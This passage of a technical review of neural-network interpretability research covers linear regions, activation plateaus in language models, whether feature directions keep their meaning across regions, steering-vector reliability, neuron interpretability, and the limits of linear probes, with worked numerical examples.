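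A unit therefore contributes the most boundaries where its sum is close to its threshold and changes quickly. For example, take a single input x and a unit with sum z(x) = 3x, whose threshold has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 0, the bell curve's height is 0.40, so the unit contributes 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 boundaries per unit of length. At x = 1, the sum is three standard deviations from the mean threshold, and the unit contributes only 0.013.

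Their main result for robustness concerns the average steepness of the whole network, which they call its total variation:

total variation = average of |∇N(x)|

where N(x) is the network's output. They prove that local complexity is at least some constant times the total variation, minus error terms. The constant depends on the noise, the number of layers and how steep the later layers can be. When it isn't too small, low local complexity forces the network to be fairly flat around the data, which makes small adversarial changes less effective.

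The bound doesn't guarantee a flat output in every network. A unit whose sum is far above its threshold for all the data contributes to the slope but adds almost nothing to the local complexity. The constant is then tiny, so the theorem allows a steep output with hardly any boundaries near the data.

In Patel and Montúfar's experiment on 1,000 handwritten digits, local complexity and total variation fell together late in training, while robustness rose. With other starting weights, the relationship was more complicated. Patel and Montúfar also prove that small weights limit local complexity, and they found that networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights typically had less of it. Networks whose internal representations vary in fewer dimensions also have a lower upper bound on local complexity. They leave open the problem of explaining when the boundaries move.

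### Stable regions in language models

Flatness can also be measured directly, without counting units. A stable region, or activation plateau, is a zone of activation space where moving the activation hardly changes the model's output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for such zones by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's.

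They ran two prompts through a model and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, but replaced its activation with a mixture of the two:

A + α(B − A)

At α = 0 this is the first prompt's activation, and at α = 1 it is the second's. For 50 values of α, they measured the distance d(α) between the resulting final-layer activation and the one at α = 0, then plotted the relative distance d(α)/d(1), which runs from 0 to 1. If the rest of the model were affine, the plot would be a straight line.

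Janiak and colleagues began with six pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token. In one pair, "The house at the end of the street was" was followed by either "very" or "in". For this and two other dissimilar pairs, the curve in Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly flat, jumped sharply and became flat again. The three similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. They conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and similar prompts probably share one.

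The researchers judged similarity themselves, and their choices are debatable. For example, they labeled one pair ending in "of" or "in" as similar and one ending in "her" or "him" as dissimilar. The difference between the two groups was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, and the researchers suggest this is because more capable models make finer distinctions.

They also examined many pairs of passages from English books. Pairs whose curves never rose much faster than a straight line consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with very sharp jumps ended in different tokens. This supports a link between the curves and the text, but not necessarily its meaning. Activations in early layers still cluster by word, so two unrelated passages could give a smooth curve just because both end in "the".

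The jumps in output were sharper in larger models and became sharper with training. Janiak and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages. The median curve was nearly straight in untrained OLMo models and grew steeper in the middle as training progressed. It stopped sharpening earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter one. A sharper median could mean that individual boundaries became sharper, or that more pairs had a boundary between them. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B show zones whose borders sharpen during training, and in some slices existing zones appear to split.

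Interpolating after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves, though they still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, an exception they do not explain.

### Many switches for one jump

Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with linear regions by counting how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switched between two prompts. The layer's units are smooth and gated, so they counted a gate as switched if its sum changed sign between α = 0 and α = 1. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates switched, although the output seemed to jump only once. They conclude that stable regions are much larger than linear regions.

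The count is a lower bound because it covers only one layer and compares only the endpoints. It also doesn't show where along the path the gates switched. The last-layer activation may have stayed near one prompt's value for most of the path and then moved quickly to the other's. All the counted gates could have switched during that jump rather than inside either stable region. Counting the switches separately for each step along the path would show where they happened.

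### What the relative curve hides

Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1, however little the output has changed, so the output can move more along one curve's plateau than along another curve's slope. Suppose that replacing one prompt's activation moves the output by 100 units for a dissimilar pair and by 5 for a similar pair. At α = 0.2, the dissimilar pair might be on a plateau at 3% of its total change, which is 3 units. The similar pair, whose curve is a straight line, would be at 20% of its total, which is 1 unit.

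A straight curve is weak evidence that two prompts share a stable region. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough step, and untrained models gave nearly straight curves even though they had no stable regions. To tell whether a region is stable, we need to measure the absolute change in output for a given change in the activation and compare it with the change elsewhere.

### Where plateaus come from

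Further experiments in October 2025 located the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The researchers again interpolated between prompts that differed in their last token, but this time recorded the activations at every later layer as well as the output. The plateaus built up gradually, as each layer flattened the ends of the curve a little more and sharpened the middle. They depended most on the number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement.

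Next they froze either the attention block or the MLP block at each layer by replacing its output with the average over the whole interpolation. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. The MLP blocks are therefore necessary for plateaus in the prompts they tested.

The plateaus also appeared in an ordinary GPT-2 Large that had been trained further to work without layer normalisation. Plateaus can therefore exist without layer normalisation, but a model that never had it might develop differently.

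A chain of small ReLU layers shows how gradual flattening can work. Let each layer compute

ramp(t) = ReLU(1.5t − 0.25) − ReLU(1.5t − 1.25)

For t between 0 and 1, this ramp is 0 up to t = 0.17, rises with a slope of 1.5, and is 1 from t = 0.83 onwards. Applying the ramp again moves values below 0.5 closer to 0 and values above 0.5 closer to 1. After four layers, the output rises from 0 at t = 0.40 to 1 at t = 0.60, with a slope of about 5, a much sharper change than any single layer makes.

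The left-hand plateau in this example contains four activation regions. Units switch at t = 0.17, 0.28 and 0.35 without affecting the output, because a later layer still sets the result to 0. The right-hand plateau also contains four regions, but its slope is zero because both of the last layer's units are on and their slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 cancel.

A plateau in a ReLU network is a union of many regions in which the output's slope is small. In a trained network the slopes are rarely exactly zero, so neighbouring regions usually keep slightly different affine maps. Crossing a boundary changes the slope but does not make the output jump, so a path can cross many boundaries with little change in output as long as the slopes stay small. The output can also change a lot within one steep linear region, where no units switch.

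The measurements in GPT-2 Large fit this description. At each step of the interpolation, the researchers computed the norm, or overall size, of the Jacobian of the MLP blocks. The norm peaked at the plateau boundary, where the output changed fastest. They also measured how many GELU units switched on or off per unit of distance in each MLP block's own input, counting a unit as on if its output was above zero. This density rose moderately at the plateau boundary. It had no similar peak elsewhere, and none for a pair of prompts without a plateau.

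Because they measured distance at the input of each block, earlier layers stretching the middle of the path can't fully explain the peak. Some switching also continued on the plateaus, which the gate count in Qwen2 couldn't show. But the density of switches rose only modestly compared with the sudden change in output. It hints at where the output changes, but the size of the Jacobian measures this more directly.

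### Plateaus in newer models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-9B, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026). The Gemma result suggests that the earlier exception doesn't apply to the whole Gemma family. However, this study used a different method, rotating an activation towards a chosen direction instead of moving it to another prompt's activation. Heimersheim also worked on the 2024 paper, so the replication isn't entirely independent.

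Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also avoid the problem with relative curves by measuring the absolute change near the end of the model. They recorded the angle at which this change crossed a threshold, which they call the plateau-breaking angle. Because some directions affected the output up to about 70 times as much as others on one measure, they set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the pair's two maximum responses.

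Their aim was to test a prediction about networks that use superposition, whose layers should suppress small amounts of interference but still respond to genuine features. A plateau should then end sooner along a feature's own direction than along a mixture of two features. They fitted this formula to the plateau's edge:

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for two directions on their own. The angle φ sets the mixture, from only the first direction at 0° to only the second at 90°, and α is the plateau-breaking angle for that mixture. If p = 2, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse once rescaled, and the two directions have no special status. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger angle to break the plateau than it would at p = 2.

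In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and different languages, each computed as a difference of means between matched prompts. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired activations, which are a stricter control. The concept directions also gave values above 2 in the other five models.

These exponents correspond to a small effect. If two directions have the same plateau-breaking angle, the sine of that angle is 6% larger for an equal mixture of them when p = 2.42, and less than 1% larger when p = 2.05. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably larger, because a difference of means only approximates the direction the model uses. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions were rotated away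 from the true ones.

The result supports a view that combines regions and directions. The output has thresholds, which a purely linear account leaves out, but they seem to be arranged partly around particular directions. The researchers acknowledge that the plateaus might reflect something other than error correction, such as a general robustness acquired in training or a tendency to push unusual activations back towards where real ones lie. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.

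In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues provided a more independent test in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved the input at a constant rate around a circle rather than along a straight path, and measured how fast the output of several layers changed. The circle was centred on the origin and passed through two activations rescaled to the same length.

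Activations from real text lay in stretches of low speed, called basins, and a stretch of high speed separated one activation from another. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance also lay in basins, but a pair of them generally shared one. The height of the barrier between two activations distinguished real pairs from these artificial ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98. Artificial activations made by shuffling each coordinate between real activations were even easier to distinguish.

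The artificial activations pass through the same network, so the barriers depend on where real data lie and aren't a general property of any two distant points. The difference appeared only over several layers and not within one, which fits the gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large. In some experiments, including this one, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the start-of-text token, so the results may not describe every prompt equally well.

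The basins were also linked to the language of the output. In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate basins. As an English activation was moved towards the Chinese basin, the model's most likely next token changed from English to Chinese near the barrier. When the basins were used to decide how far to move each activation, the model produced a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time on text from outside the tuning data, compared with 8.2% when every activation moved by the same tuned amount. This modest improvement shows that the basins' positions contain useful information about when the output will change.

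These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and none has more than 9 billion parameters. It is also unclear how basins relate to activation clusters. Barriers appeared between randomly chosen activations, which suggests many more basins than languages. But when Finlayson and colleagues looked only along the directions that separate languages, all the English activations shared one basin. The number of basins therefore seems to depend on which directions one examines. The researchers didn't test very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, and they expect the geometry there to be more complicated.

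## Does a direction keep its meaning from region to region?

A researcher who uses one direction for a concept assumes that it means the same thing wherever the activation lies. Linear regions suggest an argument against this assumption:

1. A network applies different affine maps in different regions.
2. The meaning of a direction is the effect that a step along it has on the network's output.
3. The examples of a concept fall in regions whose maps differ enough to matter.
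4. So no single direction has the same meaning for all of the concept's examples.

For ReLU networks, it is a theorem that the maps differ from region to region. Equating a direction's meaning with its effect is a choice of definition. The argument depends mostly on whether the maps differ enough to matter, which is an empirical question.

### Effects and meanings

Inside a region with local Jacobian J, a step of length t along a direction v changes the output by t·J·v. If J differs between two regions, J·v usually differs too, but that doesn't necessarily count as a change in v's meaning.

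Suppose a layer has one direction for "red" and another for "square", and a later unit computes ReLU(red + square − 1). Raising red from 0 to 1 leaves the unit at 0 if square is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if square is 1. By the effect-based definition, the "red" direction has changed its meaning. But we could also say that it means "red" in both cases, and that the network combines it with "square" to detect red squares. On this definition, a direction's meaning is the property of the input that it records, which can stay the same even when the later maps differ.

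The effect-based definition is still the relevant one for anyone who wants to edit activations. For that purpose, the disagreement between regions can be measured with

consistency = |average of J·v|² / average of |J·v|²

where both averages run over the concept's examples. The result is 1 if the response to v is the same everywhere and 0 if the responses cancel out. In the four-region network, counting each region once, x1 scores 0.17 and x2 scores 0.64, so the same set of maps can treat one direction much more consistently than another.

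Maps can differ too much across a whole dataset for one average to work, as Sattelberg and colleagues found with Inception-v3. But ten maps per class score were nearly enough, so the maps for a narrower group of images, such as the examples of one concept, may be much more alike.

In a transformer, the residual stream also helps a direction keep its effect, because each block leaves a step along v unchanged and only adds its response to it. Suppose this response is half as long as the step and at right angles to it, and the responses in two regions are unrelated to each other. The total changes in the two regions then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. After ten such blocks, the cosine would be 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Modest differences between regions can therefore add up over many layers, unless the responses in different regions are partly aligned.

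### Scaling an activation

Black and colleagues tested whether an activation's direction alone determines its meaning. They took the activation that an image produced in a hidden layer of InceptionV1, multiplied it by a constant, and ran the rest of the network. If it did, the prediction would stay the same, but scaling up the activation for a photograph of a cougar changed the prediction to "cheetah". The new class was often related to the old one, which they take as some evidence in favour of directions.

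Several readers pointed out that it is unsurprising for a network to misbehave on activations far larger than any in training, and Black and colleagues agree. They argue that a direction is valid only within some range of lengths, which the linear representation hypothesis doesn't specify. They predicted that region boundaries would mark this range, with the class changing where the scaled activation crosses a dense band of boundaries.

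The results supported this prediction only in part. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. Black and colleagues found such a peak in every direction they examined, as if a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. The boundaries thinned out beyond the original activation, yet the predicted class still changed many times there. They conclude that the boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

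Even that may be too generous, because the shell also appeared along directions made of random noise. A simple calculation produces one without any reference to meaning. Suppose the next layer's boundaries have random orientations, and every bias is half the size of a typical weighted sum at the original activation. If t is the scaling factor, the boundary density near the scaled activation is proportional to

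(1/t) · e^(−1/(8t²))

This is almost zero near the origin and highest at t = 0.5. It falls to 73% of the peak at t = 1 and 8% at t = 10. Black and colleagues found no shell in untrained networks, which fits this explanation if the biases started at zero, as they often do. Their own guess, also geometric, is that the shell appears because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

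The class changes also have simple explanations. At t = 0, every image has the same all-zero activation and so gets the same prediction. Scaling down to zero must therefore change the class of every image that the network originally assigned to a different class. As t grows, a ReLU network's units eventually stop switching, and each class score becomes a straight line in t. If one score is 5 + t and another is 2 + 2t, the second overtakes the first at t = 3, even with no region boundary nearby.

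The experiment shows that the output depends on an activation's length as well as its direction. But multiplying the whole activation strengthens every feature at once, so the experiment doesn't test whether adding one concept direction has the same effect on different examples.

### Directions that hold across clusters

Another experiment by Black and colleagues counts against the strongest version of their view. If a direction's meaning changed from region to region, even the best directions in a layer should pass through clusters with unrelated meanings.

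To find good candidates, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This method takes a table X, with one row per token and one column per unit, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ S·V

Each row of V is a direction, and the matching column of S gives that direction's strength in each token. No entry in S or V may be negative, so the method describes every activation as a sum of these directions, with none subtracted.

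Black and colleagues computed 64 such directions from the activations of one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small. Separately, they clustered the activation patterns of the same tokens and named each cluster by looking at the text. They then measured the cosine between every activation and every direction, and checked which clusters the highest cosines came from. The directions were largely monosemantic, although single neurons looked highly polysemantic. InceptionV1 gave similar results. They conclude that some feature directions are coherent across all of a layer's regions, which means the maps in those regions must be similar to some extent.

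This is a real concession, but the experiment is an easy test for directions. Two activations that each have a cosine of 0.9 with a direction must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. Activations with such high cosines are therefore fairly close together, and a clustering algorithm is likely to group them whatever they mean. Black and colleagues left out the smallest clusters and displayed only the highest similarities, so the plots do not show whether weaker activations along a direction mean something else. They also cite earlier work on the language model BERT, which found that a neuron's strongest activations can suggest a simple concept when the neuron encodes something more complex. Cosine also doesn't depend on length, although under the strong view a direction's meaning should change with length.

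One forum commenter suggested the reverse test, which would start with a polysemantic direction, project all activations onto it to give each a single number, and cluster those numbers. If each range of values had its own clear meaning, that would be surprising and strong evidence for the polytope view. The commenter argued that finding similar activations for similar inputs is much less surprising.

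### The 2022 debate

Black and colleagues posted their paper on an AI alignment research forum on 23 September 2022, and some of the best objections appeared in the comments. One commenter replied that people who hold the directions view had never claimed that a network is linear from layer to layer. Researchers interpret directions within a layer. The nonlinearities between layers turn meaningful directions into new ones, as when "red" and "square" become "red square", while a purely linear network could only mix the existing directions.

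This objection rejects the effect-based definition of meaning. It also fits how Anthropic's researchers later described linear representations in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research journal, in July 2024. They cared less about whether each feature has only one dimension than about whether features behave "mathematically linearly". Most interpretability work could adapt if some features needed several dimensions, but the field would have to start again if features weren't linear in this sense.

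Black and colleagues argue that even with a complete list of a layer's feature directions, it is hard to predict which later units will cross their thresholds without running the network, because each combination of features interferes in its own way. They allow that this interference might be negligible on the inputs a network actually receives. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much interference real inputs cause.

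The same commenter argued that layer normalisation should make training favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions, because if meaning depended on an activation's length, the rescaling before each block could move a feature into the wrong region. Sharkey, a joint first author of the paper, replied that this seemed reasonable and that a network can have both. He wrote that if every boundary passes through the origin, the regions extend to infinity and "will essentially be directions". But he expected that explanations would still have to account for the nonlinearity in each layer.

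The regions in Sharkey's example are cones, like those in each MLP of McCann's bracket-tracking transformer. Changing an activation's length therefore can't move it into another region, but adding a concept direction can. The same concept direction may still affect different activations differently.

*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* makes the same argument more formally and has the same limit. It calls a set of activations monosemantic if an MLP layer applies the same affine map to all of them. Because normalisation removes differences in length, activations that point the same way always get the same map. A reader objected that this covers only activations that consist of a single direction, because other features could push the normalised activation into a different region. The author agreed, and suggested rotating an activation gradually towards a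 direction to see how smoothly the MLP's output changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later did something similar, but measured the change near the end of the model. They found plateaus, so the output does not change at an even rate.

Another commenter asked how regions could help to combine concepts. Directions let one add "sunny day" to a photograph of a duck, but a cluster of sunny photographs offers no obvious way to do this. Sharkey called this one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. He suggested looking for directions among activation patterns instead of clustering them, but strongly expected these directions to interact, so that adding them would not always work.

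### Unreliable steering vectors

More direct evidence about effects comes from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering vectors work well for some behaviours and badly for others, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets. Each dataset has 1,000 two-choice questions about one behaviour. For example, one question offers $10 now or $100 after a week, and taking the $10 counts as short-sighted.

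For each of 250 training questions, Braun ran the model once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the other answer. He recorded the activation at the answer token after layer 13 of 32, and averaged the differences between matching and non-matching activations to get a difference-of-means vector, s. He then added s at the same layer while the model answered new questions. Tan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the effect of such vectors varied greatly between questions, and was the opposite of what was intended for a significant share of them.

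Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions and for those whose matching and non-matching activations were well separated along s. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

This is evidence against assuming that every behaviour has one good direction, but it doesn't show that region boundaries are responsible. The differences can agree poorly even in a perfectly linear representation. Suppose that choosing the behaviour shifts the activation by m, and answering "A" instead of "B" shifts it by ℓ. The difference is m + ℓ on questions where "A" matches the behaviour, and m − ℓ where "B" does. With equal numbers of both, the average is m. But if ℓ is perpendicular to m and twice as long, each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45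 with the average.

The question format also shows a weakness in the argument against global directions. To work on every question, a steering vector s must make "A" more likely on some and "B" more likely on others. A single affine map from the activation to the answer scores couldn't do this, because adding s would change the difference between the scores for "A" and "B" by the same amount on every question. The later layers must therefore respond to s differently depending on the question. When steering succeeds, the vector keeps its meaning as a behaviour because its immediate effect on the scores varies. So different maps do not imply different meanings, unless "output" means the raw scores.

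The failures are harder to interpret because they could have several causes. A vector that favours the letter "A" would have the wrong effect on every question where "B" matches the behaviour, and Tan and colleagues traced part of the unreliability to such preferences. Braun suggests that the vector may also push activations where the model never learned to process them, that the geometry may change with the context, or that different questions may need steps of different lengths. Stable regions would cause the last problem, because a step of fixed length could take one activation out of its region but leave another inside its own.

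Braun also built steering vectors from seven styles of training prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Different directions can have the same effect, so this doesn't mean that the behaviour has seven meanings. Near a given activation, a small step s changes the gap between two answer scores by g · s, where g is the gradient of that gap. Two equally long vectors that are 60° apart have the same effect if each makes an angle of 30° with g. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a great many directions satisfy this condition.

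### Neurons with one main job

Black and colleagues turned to regions partly because individual neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. A series of studies in 2026 challenged that premise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. They found that the neurons were just as sparse, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause particular outputs.

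*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata and others could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He now attributes this to problems with the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This matters for the polytope view because Black and colleagues' example, a neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, comes from a late layer of InceptionV1.

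Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize concisely. One of its tests used a Qwen model that activates only some of its blocks for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's active blocks and setting the others to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Some neurons have more than one job, such as one that mainly concerns Colorado but is occasionally used for tornadoes.

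inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has far more neurons in total. Individual neurons may be easy to interpret while a full account of one prediction gets longer.

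In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closest to testing whether a direction keeps its meaning. An MLP neuron always writes along one fixed vector in the residual stream, and they examined what this vector contributes to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. That consistency would be hard to explain if the responses in later layers were as unrelated as in the ten-block calculation.

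Whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on how meaning is defined. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic if meaning is defined by the inputs that activate it, but has one meaning if it is defined by the neuron's effect. The argument against global directions relies on the effect-based definition, under which some of the neurons that motivated the polytope view are no longer polysemantic.

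This is consistent with the mathematics of regions. For a single hidden layer of ReLU units, the region determines which terms a·wᵀ appear in the Jacobian, but each unit's incoming weights w and outgoing weights a are the same in every region. A deeper network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so the effect of a unit's outgoing weights on the final output still depends on which later units are on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) accordingly describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", and reports that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. If most neurons can be understood individually, a region can be described by listing its important active neurons. This is closer to a description built from combinable parts, which clusters could not provide.

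It is less clear how well these findings hold on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one reason to interpret models is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested, so the range of prompts in a study matters. An ordinary sample of text is likely to miss a neuron's rare second use, like the tornado response. It is also unknown whether the results apply to leading companies' models with unpublished architectures.

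## What a linear probe shows when a concept spans several clusters

A linear probe reads the activations of a single layer, so its accuracy depends only on where examples with and without the concept lie in that layer's activation space. If the examples form several clusters, the probe's accuracy depends on how those clusters are arranged. Replacing every later layer would not change the accuracy, whether or not the new layers are linear and however many region boundaries they add.

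Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, measured how much a probe's score and a model's output depend on different internal features. In Gemma-2-2B, they traced which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the model's next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. When they removed the features that mattered only to the token, it changed every time, but the probe's score fell by less than 1%. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases.

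### Separating unrelated clusters

Suppose each cluster is tight enough to treat as a single point. In a space of d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points, as long as the points are affinely independent. This means that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. To see why, give each point xᵢ a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for a w and b with

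w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every point. This is a system of at most d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, namely the d entries of w and the number b. Affine independence makes the equations independent, so they have a solution whatever the labels are.

A straight line can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe there could produce any labelling of 4,097 suitably placed clusters. Beyond that number, a hyperplane in d dimensions can still produce half of all possible labellings of 2(d + 1) points in general position, which is 8,194 points in this case.

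A probe can therefore score perfectly on a "concept" that is only a list of clusters. For example, we could label three of the clusters that Black and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small as positive (DNA sequences, web addresses and figure references) and three as negative (decimal points, medical patients and spans of time). If the clusters are tight, a linear probe can learn this meaningless category and will also do well on held-out examples from the same six clusters.

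Control tasks use this. Words tend to form separate clusters in early layers, so giving words random labels amounts to labelling clusters arbitrarily. For statistics about pairs or triples of tokens, Wang and colleagues assigned the random labels to pairs or triples instead. Subtracting the control score corrects only for the kind of cluster that was randomly labelled, so randomising labels by word doesn't correct for clusters formed by topic or prompt template.

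### A worked model of several clusters

Most concepts of interest presumably lie somewhere between an arbitrary list of clusters and a single clean direction. The following model is an illustration, not a description of any measured network. It has k tight clusters, half with the concept (y = +1) and half without it (y = −1). The mean of cluster i is

r·eᵢ + yᵢ·s·u

Here eᵢ is a direction that belongs to cluster i alone, and u is a direction the concept shares across clusters. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. r sets how far apart the clusters are, and s sets how far the concept moves an activation along u.

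The best-margin probe is the w of length 1 that keeps every training cluster as far as possible on the correct side of the boundary. By symmetry, it gives each cluster's own direction the same weight a, with the sign of the cluster's label, and gives the shared direction a weight c. Its score on each training cluster is r·a + s·c, counting scores on the correct side as positive. Since w has length 1, k·a² + c² = 1. The largest possible score is

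M = √(s² + r²/k)

which it reaches when a = r/(kM) and c = s/M. A new cluster has a direction of its own to which the probe gives no weight, so only the shared part contributes, and the score is s·c = s²/M.

The table uses r = 10 and s = 1. For the accuracies, each cluster also has a normally distributed spread of 0.5 in every direction.

| Training clusters | Score on training clusters | Score on a new cluster | Accuracy on training clusters | Accuracy on a new cluster |
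|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.10 | 0.20 | 100% | 65% |
| 40 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 100% | 86% |
| 400 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 99% | 96% |

With four clusters, the probe mostly learns to tell the clusters apart, and its direction is 79° from u, the concept direction that all the clusters share. With 400 clusters, the angle falls to 27°. When there are k clusters, learning one cluster's direction helps with only 1/k of the data, whereas learning u helps with all of it, so adding clusters shifts the probe's weight towards u. As the number of clusters grows, the probe gets better at detecting the concept, but its scores on the training clusters get worse.

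If s = 0, there is no shared direction. A probe trained on four clusters still scores 5 on each of them, with perfect accuracy, but does no better than chance on a new one. Testing it on held-out examples from the same four clusters would not reveal this failure. To check whether a probe has found something general, researchers should therefore train it on many clusters and test it on whole clusters left out of training.

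Fitting the probe differently would not help here. The difference of means is 2s·u plus 2r/k times the sum of the yᵢ·eᵢ, which points in the same direction as the best-margin probe. It would help to use data in which every cluster contains examples of both labels, with means r·eᵢ + s·u and r·eᵢ − s·u, because the cluster then gives no information about the label. The best-margin probe is then u itself, and it scores s on both old and new clusters. This only works if the concept moves activations in the same direction in every cluster, which is an empirical question.

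### XOR and negation

For some arrangements of clusters, no linear probe can classify every cluster correctly. In the XOR pattern, four clusters sit at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the label is positive when the two coordinates have the same sign. A linear probe gives each point x the score w·x + b, which should be positive for the positive corners and negative for the others. The w terms cancel when the scores of two opposite corners are added, so the two positive corners' scores sum to 2b, and so do the two negative corners' scores. Classifying all four correctly would therefore require b to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. The best linear probe gets three corners right, for an accuracy of 75%.

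This doesn't contradict the theorem, because four points in a plane can't be affinely independent. If one corner moves 0.4 out of the plane into a third dimension, a flat boundary can separate the two labels with a margin of about 0.10.

Language models may produce such shifts by accident. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B with statements about cities. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe could predict the XOR of these two properties almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for it. One commenter suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would move a corner out of the plane.

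Only the accuracy on held-out statements counts as evidence, because a linear probe can fit about 2,400 training statements perfectly in 5,120 dimensions. The result may not hold in every model. In another model, a commenter got over 90% accuracy on the two separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe that detected only whether at least one of the features was present would also reach 75%.

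A readable XOR can harm other probes when a feature that never varied in their training data changes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for concept a on data in which an unrelated feature b is always absent. In that data, a and "a XOR b" have the same value, so the probe gives weight to both. When b is present, the two have opposite values, so the XOR counts against the correct answer. If the XOR direction is 0.3 times as strong as the direction for a, the probe's score for the correct answer falls from 1.04 to 0.87. If the two directions are equally strong, the score falls to zero.

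Negation is a natural example of XOR, because adding "not" flips whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUC on the negated statements was close to 0 (chance is 0.5), meaning that the probes ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. One reading is that these layers encode whether the city and the country match, but not yet the effect of "not".

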